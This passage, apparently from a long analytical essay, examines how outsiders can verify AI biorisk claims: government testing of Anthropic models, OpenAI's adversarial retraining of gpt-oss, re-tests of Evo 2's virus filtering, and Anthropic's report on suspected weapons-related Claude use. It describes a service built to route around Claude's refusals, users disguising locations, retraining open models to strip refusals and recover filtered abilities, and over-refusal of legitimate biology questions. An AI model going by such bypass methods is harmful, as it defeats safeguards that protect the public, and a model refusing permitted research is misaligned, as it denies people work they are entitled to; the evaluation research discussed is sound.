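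Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". The public heard the government testers' verdict from Anthropic, which reported that CAISI, as the American institute was then called, had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

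The government's actions can be defended. Publishing a working bypass before anyone had fixed it could have helped attackers, and a suspension of less than three weeks is a small disruption if the danger was real. That argument became much weaker once the new classifier was running. The government could then have explained what it had feared and why the fix satisfied it, leaving out the technical details. Outsiders would find a similar order over biology even harder to judge, because researchers cannot safely repeat a weapons experiment on eight older models in two weeks.

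Afterwards Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power. These would improve the tests, but they would also make the testers more dependent on the company, which could withdraw the help.

### Who tells the public what the testers found

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November, the institute's officials were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited by ABC News. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought the connection could bring the institute more influence and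 money.

The rules for testing are secret too. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

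Some work connected to the institute still becomes public. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it developed with the institute, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. A published test lets outsiders see how the government might measure a danger, but not what the government found when it tested an unreleased model.

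Government testers, like arms inspectors, depend on consent. UNMOVIC could search Iraq only while the Iraqi government let it in. But Iraq faced a Security Council resolution and the threat of war if it refused, whereas Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from the British institute and release it anyway. Some arms treaties require consent in advance. A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention accepts inspections as a condition of membership, so inspectors do not have to negotiate access from scratch for each visit.

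Inspectors also report to someone who can question them. Blix, for example, gave his findings to the Security Council in open session. When a government institute gives its findings only to officials and the developer, the public cannot check either those findings or the developer's own claims.

The effect of that swap can be large. In the earlier worked example, a check detected a real danger 60% of the time and gave no false alarms, so a reassuring result brought a 50% belief down to about 29%. Now suppose that officials turn half of the testers' alarming findings into reassuring statements. A dangerous model then gets a reassuring statement in 70% of cases: 40% because the testers missed the danger and 30% because officials concealed it. The belief should fall only to

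(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41.

There is no public evidence that officials in either country have concealed the result of a biology test, but readers who cannot see the findings cannot rule it out. The 2024 arrangement between the two governments reduced this problem, because officials in both would have had to agree to conceal the same result.

### What Europe requires

In the European Union, outside testing depends less on developers' voluntary cooperation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and it lets the European Commission request access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which also calls for independent evaluators in many cases.

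The code still gives the developer a lot of discretion. A company may go without outside evaluators if its model is similar enough to one already accepted as safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. It must give any evaluators it does use "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code explains "appropriate" only by referring to best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" methods, without saying what any of these involves. They suggest that the three terms match their three levels. On that reading, a developer could meet the lowest standard by letting testers ask questions and telling them very little.

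Regulators could make the rule more precise by tying the level of access testers get to what the developer claims. A developer that says its model cannot help with biological weapons should have to provide a version without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. If a developer admits the danger and relies on its safeguards, it should have to give testers enough time for a serious attempt to break them, since experts needed more than seven hours to break one set in 2025.

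After the Fable episode, Anthropic itself called for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Equal rules would remove one reason to refuse testing, since no company would lose time to a competitor that skipped the tests. The rules would need to cover publication as well as access, because the public could check very little if officials could enter every laboratory but keep every result secret.

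## Models anyone can download: gpt-oss, Evo 2 and independent repetition

A developer can refuse to let a government institute test a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse, and anyone with suitable computers can test the model for as long as they like.

Two models released in 2025 came with biorisk claims that outsiders could examine in this way. OpenAI said that its language model gpt-oss would not be dangerous enough to withhold even if an attacker retrained it. Evo 2's developers said they had made the DNA model less capable with dangerous viruses by leaving those viruses out of its training data.

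### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. The company had trained both models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can train an open model further to remove its refusals. Testing only the models as released would therefore have revealed little about what a determined attacker could get from them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible at biology. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

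OpenAI tested whether the retrained model reached the threshold it calls High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It compared the model with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, because it had already judged o3 to be below High. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

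The paper's abstract says that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, a claim that fits OpenAI's tests better than SecureBio's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio found that the retrained model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks and had experts question it, so the two descriptions may cover different evidence.

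The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On one such test, ProtocolQA, none of the models reached the median expert's score of 42%.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. The retrained version was generally the best of the open models, but often by a small margin. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had not retrained the rival models, so the true gap was probably smaller. The clearest exception was a new troubleshooting test, on which gpt-oss beat its open rivals even before the extra training.

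OpenAI concluded that the retrained model was below High. It accepted that the release might add slightly to publicly available biological capability, but thought it would not significantly advance the frontier.

### What the reviewers could and could not see

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was below High. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers, pointed out that o3 had outscored experts on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA. The judgment that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on that test. A reviewer suggested dropping it from the criteria because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a safety signal the other tests did not.

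METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for reaching High. OpenAI answered that it considers all the evidence together, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds". It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed the thresholds.

The other reviewers were SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. All three received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question its authors for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 17 from METR. The review led OpenAI to correct a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and to add a protocol test whose answers could not have leaked into the training data.

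OpenAI kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise, or about the possibility of a company retraining gpt-oss heavily for legitimate biology and then publishing the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft from its published account, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

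OpenAI said it asked for a review rather than an independent repetition because few organizations outside the major developers have the equipment and skills for such an experiment. That was a fair reason before the release, when time was short. After the release, anyone with the equipment and skills could try to repeat the experiment.

### What outsiders can repeat

| Part of the gpt-oss study | What outsiders have | What they lack |
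|---|---|---|
| The model | The released weights | The retrained version, and the near-final version OpenAI started from |
| The extra training | Their own data and methods | OpenAI's private data and software |
| Comparison with open models | The same rival models | Little |
| Comparison with o3 | The public version, while OpenAI offers it | A version that does not refuse |
| Biology tests | The original ProtocolQA questions, and SecureBio's tests if SecureBio agrees | OpenAI's unpublished questions |
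| The conclusion "below High" | A definition in words | The thresholds |

OpenAI did not publish the retrained version. Publishing it would have given attackers the finished product, so the decision is hard to fault, but it means nobody else can reproduce OpenAI's scores exactly. If an outside team retrained gpt-oss and got lower scores, it could not tell whether OpenAI had overestimated the danger or was better at training models.

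Higher scores would be much easier to interpret. If even one team got clearly dangerous help from gpt-oss, that would refute OpenAI's claim, regardless of the team's method or what OpenAI had kept private. So with the published weights, outsiders can test whether the claim understates the risk, which is the error that matters most for safety, even though most of the original study is inaccessible to them.

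In a side experiment, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but it had not halved o4-mini's biology data. The two models did about equally well at biology, so the reduction had no visible effect. This result is relevant to Evo 2, whose developers went further and left out an entire category of data.

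### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as chatbots learn to predict the next piece of a text. Biologists can use it to estimate things such as whether a mutation is likely to damage a gene. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained the larger of the model's two versions on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They published the weights, the code and the training data. The training data does not include the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes humans, other animals and plants.

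Brixi and colleagues then found that Evo 2 was bad at predicting the sequences of the missing viruses, and that its estimates of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements. They took this as a sign that the omission had worked as intended. ScienceBlog reports that when they tried to make the model produce such proteins, they got sequences they called "effectively random".

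These checks covered the model as released. But viral genomes are widely available, and anyone can train an open model further on data its makers left out. In late 2025 two research teams tested how much difference this extra training would make.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) gave the smaller version of Evo 2 extra training on viral genomes. The model quickly and cheaply regained its ability to predict sequences from viruses closely related to those in the extra training data. For more distant relatives, its predictions improved somewhat in one experiment and not significantly in another.

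The extra training also raised the rank correlation between the model's estimates of mutation effects and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The new correlation is close to that of a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses from its training data, but it is still weak. Its square is about 0.027, so the model's ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the measured ranking.

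The more surprising result required no retraining. Wei and colleagues found that the original Evo 2's internal activity already contained enough information about mutation effects to make predictions about as good as the unfiltered model's. Brixi and colleagues had measured the probability the model assigned to each sequence, which did not reveal this. The difference is an elicitation gap, and outsiders could find it only because they had the weights. With a closed model, they would have needed white-box access, which developers rarely grant.

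In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call Evo 2's predictive abilities too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponize easily. They had data on illness severity for only one type of virus.

The other team got weaker results. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also retrained the smaller version, then tested whether it could pick out mutations that help a virus evade antibodies, using a virus absent from its training data. Given one such mutation and one ordinary mutation, the retrained model would rank them correctly about 59% of the time. The original model did no better than chance, and an existing specialized tool scored about 80%. On a dozen other viruses absent from its training data, the retrained model predicted sequences slightly better than a control version trained on viruses that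 infect only bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Black and colleagues may have underestimated what is possible, because they lacked the computing power to let the model process long stretches of DNA and did not test whether it could generate new sequences. But the specialized tool scored much better, which suggests that, for this task at least, a retrained Evo 2 would add little to what people already have.

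Two of the team's six members had also worked on Evo 2, so this re-test was not fully independent. If anything, that makes the finding more believable, because those two had little to gain from showing that their own model's safeguard was weak. The team withheld its code and some details of its method as infohazards, although other researchers can ask for the code. Readers who doubt the result can also design their own experiment on the same file.

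The re-tests did not overturn the makers' measurements of the released model, and Black and colleagues got a similar result for it. But they showed that an ability missing from a model's output can still be present in the model file, or can appear later. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes such omissions as slowing or deterring attackers rather than blocking them, which fits both sets of results. Both re-tests were public before *Nature* published *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* in March 2026, whereas Meselson needed 15 years to get as far with his investigation of Sverdlovsk.

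### The same file, years later

Published weights are the best thing to re-test. Two teams can confirm that they hold identical copies by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file. The developer cannot quietly improve the model after a critic finds a fault, or withdraw it when the results become embarrassing. A negative result need not be final, because someone with a better method can test the same file again in five years. Wei and colleagues ran a harder test of this kind when they examined the internals of Evo 2.

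Evo 2's training data are also public, so anyone can search them to confirm that the viruses are missing. OpenAI did not publish the training data for gpt-oss, so outsiders have to accept its description of what it removed.

Closed models can change while they are being tested. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers got access to the OpenAI model on 26 October 2026 and reported their first findings four days later. One version, with its biological filters switched off, had refused only 2.1% of requests in a test related to DNA-order screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and released the model on 17 November.

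This was good for safety because the testers found a weakness and the developer fixed it before the public could exploit it. But nobody else can now confirm that the weakness existed. SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards, which OpenAI has never released, so outsiders will have to rely on SecureBio and OpenAI for its scores.

A model can keep changing after its release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer. Because the models' names stayed the same, a researcher who got a different result from SecureBio's could not tell whether one of them had made a mistake or the model had changed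 between the tests.

Eventually a developer stops offering an old closed model. It may keep a copy, but outsiders can no longer run it, so any claim about it becomes a claim about the past, like the Soviet doctors' account of the meat. Access can also end suddenly, as it did with Fable 5. Outsiders could never repeat the tests behind Amodei's 2023 Senate claim, because they never had the version of the model that Anthropic's experts questioned.

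### Using open models to check claims about closed ones

If a closed model is out of reach, researchers can test an open model of similar ability. How well this works depends on how far open models lag behind, and the estimates vary with the method:

| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General benchmarks, June 2026 | 3.4 months, down from nearly 10 in December 2024 |
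| Epoch AI, June 2026 | An index of general capability | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The short estimates may understate how far open models lag. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reported Epoch AI's figure but noted that it used a generous definition of catching up. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models train for the public tests, deliberately or not.

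No comparably careful estimate for biology appears to exist. SecureBio puts the lag at around four months but does not say it measured this on biology. The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks combined, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

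The gpt-oss study gives another rough estimate of the lag, about four months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, and the retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests. The true lag was probably longer, because gpt-oss had received special training in biology, did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and could not attempt questions with images.

SecureBio's tests of open and closed models could provide a better estimate. For each open model, an analyst would look for the earliest closed model with the same score. The analyst would have to correct for refusals first, or open models would appear to have caught up sooner than they have.

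Refusals also mean that differences in models' abilities don't match differences in the help users get. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) compared several models on one legitimate research question. An expert gave the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85% for their best answers and Claude Opus 5 75%, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question scored by one expert is too little evidence to rank the models, but a biologist who had only Opus 5.5 would have got no answer to this question.

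Because open models lag behind closed ones, tests on them support only some conclusions about closed models. If an open model gives novices real help in a laboratory, closed models that score higher on the same kinds of task probably can too, at least with their safeguards off. But a better closed model might help novices even if the open model doesn't. Open models are therefore more useful for confirming that closed models have become dangerous than for confirming that they are safe. Researchers also cannot use them to test a company's private filters.

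The length of trials makes the problem worse. Suppose an open model matches the best closed model of three months earlier, and a laboratory trial with it takes a year. By the time the results appear, the best closed models will be 15 months ahead of the model tested. Such a trial can still check old claims. For example, researchers could use an open model that matches Claude Opus 4 on private biology tests to find out whether Anthropic's 2025 warning about novices was justified.

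NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* predicts that unequal access to data will widen the gap between open biology models, such as Evo 2, and proprietary ones. A company that trains on its own laboratory results could build a model with no open equivalent, and outsiders would struggle even to guess what it can do.

### The price of making models easy to check

But attackers can download the weights as easily as researchers can. *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that nobody can centrally monitor how people use an open model. The developer cannot block a suspicious user, repair a safeguard or recall the file. Open models also start with weaker safeguards. In SecureBio's refusal test, even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. In a separate test by SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

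OpenAI argued that releasing gpt-oss would make little difference because similar models were already available. Even if that is true of every release, the releases can add up to a large change. If each of five open models scores three points higher than the best one before it, together they raise the top score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. The release decision then depends again on the thresholds OpenAI has not published.

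A better reply is that restricting access can also harm safety. NTI warns that it may make biology models' abilities harder to see, which complicates decisions about how to govern them. If Evo 2's weights had not been released, other researchers would probably still believe that leaving the viruses out of its training data had removed its knowledge of them. Developers of later models might then have relied on the same safeguard when far more was at stake.

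SecureBio also argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can download a permissive model that is nearly as good. That is a poor reason to publish a model clearly more capable than the existing open ones, because doing so would shorten the few months in which the safeguards help.

Those months could be useful for testing. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes examining biological models during an embargo, before they become widely available, with tests that account for abilities a model could gain from additional data. Both Evo 2 re-tests could have taken place during such an embargo. If the results had been alarming, the makers could still have kept the weights private.

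Most of the scientific benefit comes from letting critics examine a fixed file, which doesn't require giving it to everyone. The developer of a closed model could deposit a frozen copy, along with the safeguards-off version it tested, with a government institute that admits vetted researchers for years after the public service ends. The copy would be a target for thieves, and the researchers would depend on the institute's permission. Publishing the weights is simpler and lets far more people look for mistakes if the model is well below any dangerous threshold. When a model is near or above one, a deposited copy would still let researchers try to prove the developer wrong without making the weights available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

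## Anthropic's 2026 report on suspected weapons research by Claude users

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The claim is about what particular people were doing, and nearly all the evidence is in the company's private logs, so neither published weights nor a deposited copy of a model would help anyone check it.

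The five cases were part of a long report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, which also covered hacking, propaganda and fraud. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind about biological weapons before. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

### The five cases

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, and they reached Claude through a service that hid its users' locations. Anthropic said the filter had blocked every exchange about the application, though Claude later helped edit the project's research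 documents.

Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks through a rented American server and an anonymous email account. Labels in the data suggested that the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic estimated that Claude had given limited, mostly clerical help with analysis and planning, because the company's filters had confined the researcher to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

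The third case involved a reseller that passed messages from more than a dozen customers to Claude through a disguised account. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research at a state-linked laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic did not estimate how much the model helped overall, but it supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

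A researcher in a state-supported program used Claude to catalogue venom toxins and build software for designing new versions of them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but Anthropic said the same work could produce harmful compounds. It also cited international assessments that had raised concerns about research on this class of toxins in the same location.

In the last case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, asking it to keep the identities of some toxins and viral proteins vague. Anthropic did not estimate how much Claude helped in either toxin case. It said its filter let most of the work through by design, because the filter is meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

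Only the bird flu case came with an estimate of uplift. That estimate rests on Anthropic's reading of the messages and its general knowledge of the two models, since nobody did the same research without Claude for comparison. The orthopoxvirus application shows that Opus 5 can save a scientist a lot of time on desk work. It doesn't show how much time the model would save in the laboratory, and neither does the Active Site trial, because its participants were beginners.

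### A claim that nobody can rerun

A test score is a claim about a model, so other people can check it by giving the same model the same questions. Sending these researchers' messages to Claude again would show how the model answers, but not who the researchers were, where they worked or what they did with the answers.

To check the cases, outsiders would have to read the logs and compare them with evidence from other sources. They could confirm some parts of the claim more fully than others.

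| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Users in blocked countries reached Claude in disguise | Network traffic and account details | Network operators, and other AI companies with the same users |
| Some worked for state or military institutions | Grant applications, progress reports and messages | Anyone who knew the names, using publications and funding records |
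| The research could also help a weapons program | The content of the conversations | Biologists, if Anthropic let them read the conversations |
| The research was part of a weapons program | None, because Anthropic does not claim this | An intelligence agency with other sources |

In the chikungunya case, another company may have some of the missing evidence. The service's developers built it to send prompts to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them, so the competitor may have logs of what the scientists asked next. Anthropic said it had shared its findings with the affected AI developers, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether that model had answered.

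### What the outside reviewers saw

Two outsiders reviewed the report before its release, according to Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, now at the Council on Strategic Risks, a research organization, oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon under President Obama. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, led a review of national biosecurity preparedness under Obama and briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

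Volz does not mention either of them seeing the conversations or account records, and neither does Anthropic. The company gave government authorities its findings on the chikungunya case, but did not say whether it gave them the records too. There is no public sign that anyone outside Anthropic has checked the cases against the logs. A reviewer who reads only the finished text can object to a hazardous detail or a weak inference, but cannot tell whether the company misread a message or left out an innocent explanation.

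Weber went well beyond Anthropic's description of the cases, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Anthropic had evidence of state funding or state institutions in several of the cases, which supports "state-sponsored", but it had not concluded that anyone was developing weapons. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Weber may have known things from his time in government that justified the phrase "weapons developers", but he cited none.

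Anthropic wasn't entirely consistent either. In the biology section, it said it was not asserting any intent to harm, and that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". But in the introduction, it described the whole report as being about "threat actors" who had tried to use Claude for "malicious activity". Someone who read only the introduction would think Anthropic was making a much stronger accusation.

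Other people's summaries added further errors. Gounder, a physician whose article is otherwise among the more careful ones, described the orthopoxvirus project as an attempt to make the viruses better at evading immune defenses. According to Anthropic, the application focused explicitly on weakening the virus, although the resulting knowledge could serve either purpose. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) summarized all five cases as requests for help "enhancing pathogens or toxins", and thought they had intensified the debate over slowing AI down. Readers can check these summaries against Anthropic's report, but they don't have access to the logs they would need to check the report itself.

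### Why Anthropic withheld the names

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with what it called the specific biological agents and research techniques. It did name the chikungunya virus, so it presumably meant details such as the particular toxins and strains. It explained that the people involved were working scientists who could be harmed if they or their laboratories were identified.

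There is good reason to withhold the scientists' names. If they were doing ordinary research, a public link to biological weapons could ruin their careers, and a later correction might not repair the damage. Some might also face punishment at home for using an American service or for revealing details of a state program.

The case for withholding the countries' names is weaker. In the same report, Anthropic named the country in each of its six conventional-weapons cases, of which three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It may have been more confident about those cases, since the purpose of software for guiding an attack drone is fairly clear. For some biological work, naming the country might also identify the laboratory, because few places handle live orthopoxviruses. That argument applies less well to someone designing toxins on a computer.

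Secrecy also harms the scientists, because nobody can clear them of suspicion. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that judging whether research belongs to a weapons program takes much more context, including the researcher's other publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and separate evidence that the country has an active weapons program. Outsiders can't look up any of this without the names.

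Anthropic could let a small group of biologists and arms-control specialists read the conversations in confidence and publish whether they agreed with Anthropic's descriptions. More people would then see the scientists' unpublished work, which is an intrusion if the work is innocent. But the reviewers could keep the names secret, and they might conclude that some cases did not deserve suspicion.

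### How much a disguise reveals

Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the five cases as evidence of a secret weapons program. The pathogens Anthropic discussed occur naturally in various parts of the world and threaten public health, so he did not find research on them suspicious in itself. Anthropic had cited a link to a military institute as one reason for its concern about the chikungunya project. Koblentz did not consider such a link conclusive, because the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

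Anthropic said the bird flu case showed that researchers were aware of "the need to maintain a covert identity". Koblentz accepted that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, but said these scientists might simply have wanted the best tools for their work. Another specialist in AI and biosecurity, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, also said the cases could involve legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in America and Europe.

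Anthropic's figures give some support to the innocent explanation. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning they could serve peaceful or harmful ends. The company did not say how many were in each group, and "most" of 35 could mean 18 or 34. It would also have missed any efforts it failed to link to those institutions, so the 35 are only a rough guide to what such users do with Claude.

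Anyone who uses Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it has to get around the block, whatever they are working on. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the 35 efforts served a weapons program and that all 35 groups disguised their locations. Learning that a particular group had done so would leave the probability that it was the weapons project at 1 in 35, or about 3%.

Concealment that ordinary scientists rarely need would be more informative. The researcher in the fifth case asked Claude to keep some of the toxins and proteins vague in progress reports. Suppose half of all weapons projects would do this, but only 5% of other projects. The probability for a project that did it would then be

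0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 34 × 0.05) = 0.5 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.23.

That would be a rise from 3% to 23%, which is a good reason to investigate further. But scientists may also be vague to protect unpublished results or commercial secrets. If a quarter of ordinary projects did the same, the probability would be only about 6%. Anthropic has not published anything that would help readers choose between these figures, such as how often its other biology users ask for vague wording.

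The service in the chikungunya case also tried to get around Claude's refusals. That looks worse than hiding a location, but a service with many ordinary virologists as customers would have a commercial reason to do it, since models often refuse legitimate biology work.

### Reading partial traces

Anthropic worked much like an intelligence agency. It inferred an institution from a grant application, a location from network traffic, and possession of a virus from the labels on some data. Each inference is reasonable, but a conclusion that depends on several of them is less certain than any one of them.

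Anthropic's conclusion about the bird flu case leaves out uncertainty it had acknowledged earlier. Anthropic said all its evidence pointed to a research plan in its very early phases. Two paragraphs later, it concluded that the case was evidence of active laboratory programs that develop the skills and materials needed to create more dangerous pathogens. Both statements could be true if the group already had the virus and was planning new experiments with it. But the second depends heavily on the data labels, and Anthropic had said these made it only likely that the group had samples.

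Anthropic also argued that skilled weapons scientists would make their work look harmless, and that some might not know its real purpose, like many employees of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat. Both points have a historical basis, but together they make suspicion very hard to remove, because a peaceful explanation or a sincere denial would be only weak evidence of innocence. American analysts reasoned this way when they dismissed Iraq's correct explanation of the aluminium tubes as a cover story. Anthropic avoided their mistake by leaving the question of intent open.

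Anthropic faced a similar ambiguity when later documents from the chikungunya project described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function rather than a gain. The scientists may have changed their plans, changed only the wording, or accurately described a different aspect of the same changes. Anthropic mentioned the new description but didn't say which explanation it favored.

In one respect, Anthropic's evidence was much better than the CIA's on Iraq. American analysts received Curveball's account through translators and summaries, but Anthropic could read exactly what many of its users had typed, sometimes over several weeks. The users also weren't trying to persuade anyone that a weapons program existed. If they weren't entirely truthful about their work, they had more reason to make it sound harmless.

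Even a complete conversation with Claude does not show what happened in the laboratory or what the user asked other models. Some of the chikungunya service's traffic went through a channel with zero data retention, which means that the AI provider does not store the content of conversations. In the orthopoxvirus case, many unrelated people sent messages through a single account, so Anthropic first had to work out which messages belonged together.

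Anthropic can also act on its suspicions by banning the user, which intelligence analysts usually cannot do. A ban may stop Claude from helping the user, but Anthropic also loses evidence of what the user does next. In the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days of the ban in May. By watching the renewed use, Anthropic learned that the service was being redesigned to send more biology questions to other companies' models, with Claude writing much of the code.

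Because filters cannot reliably detect a user's intent, Anthropic wants AI developers to offer their best biological capabilities only to verified users, and to keep enough data to identify misuse. Weber also called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers. The case for these limits depends less on whether the five projects were weapons research, because if ordinary scientists can get around the blocks, weapons scientists probably can too.

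Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the attempts and disclosing them publicly, but noted that both steps were voluntary. The United States has no policy requiring developers to assess their models for such biological risks. A company that found similar conversations and did not disclose them might never attract attention.

### MI5's warning and its new centre

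On 13 October 2026, a month after Anthropic's report, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said in a speech that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He said this was the misuse that worried him most, and that it had not happened yet. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he did not say that any of them were working on biological weapons.

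McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. The centre uses specialists from Britain's cyber security and organized crime agencies and from the AI Security Institute, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

The centre could combine two kinds of evidence that AI companies and model testers rarely have together. The AI Security Institute knows what models can do with their safeguards off, while MI5 knows something about who wants to cause harm and what they have tried. If Anthropic or another developer shared its logs, the centre's analysts could also look for the context that Koblentz said was missing.

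McCallum said the new centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments did not offer competing views. The Iraq estimate is a warning against this, because the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the majority about the aluminium tubes and were right. The centre will be more useful if it tells ministers about such disagreements and the reasons for them.

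Specialists also disagree about who poses the danger. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that these experts thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled groups and states. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She added that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remained large obstacles.

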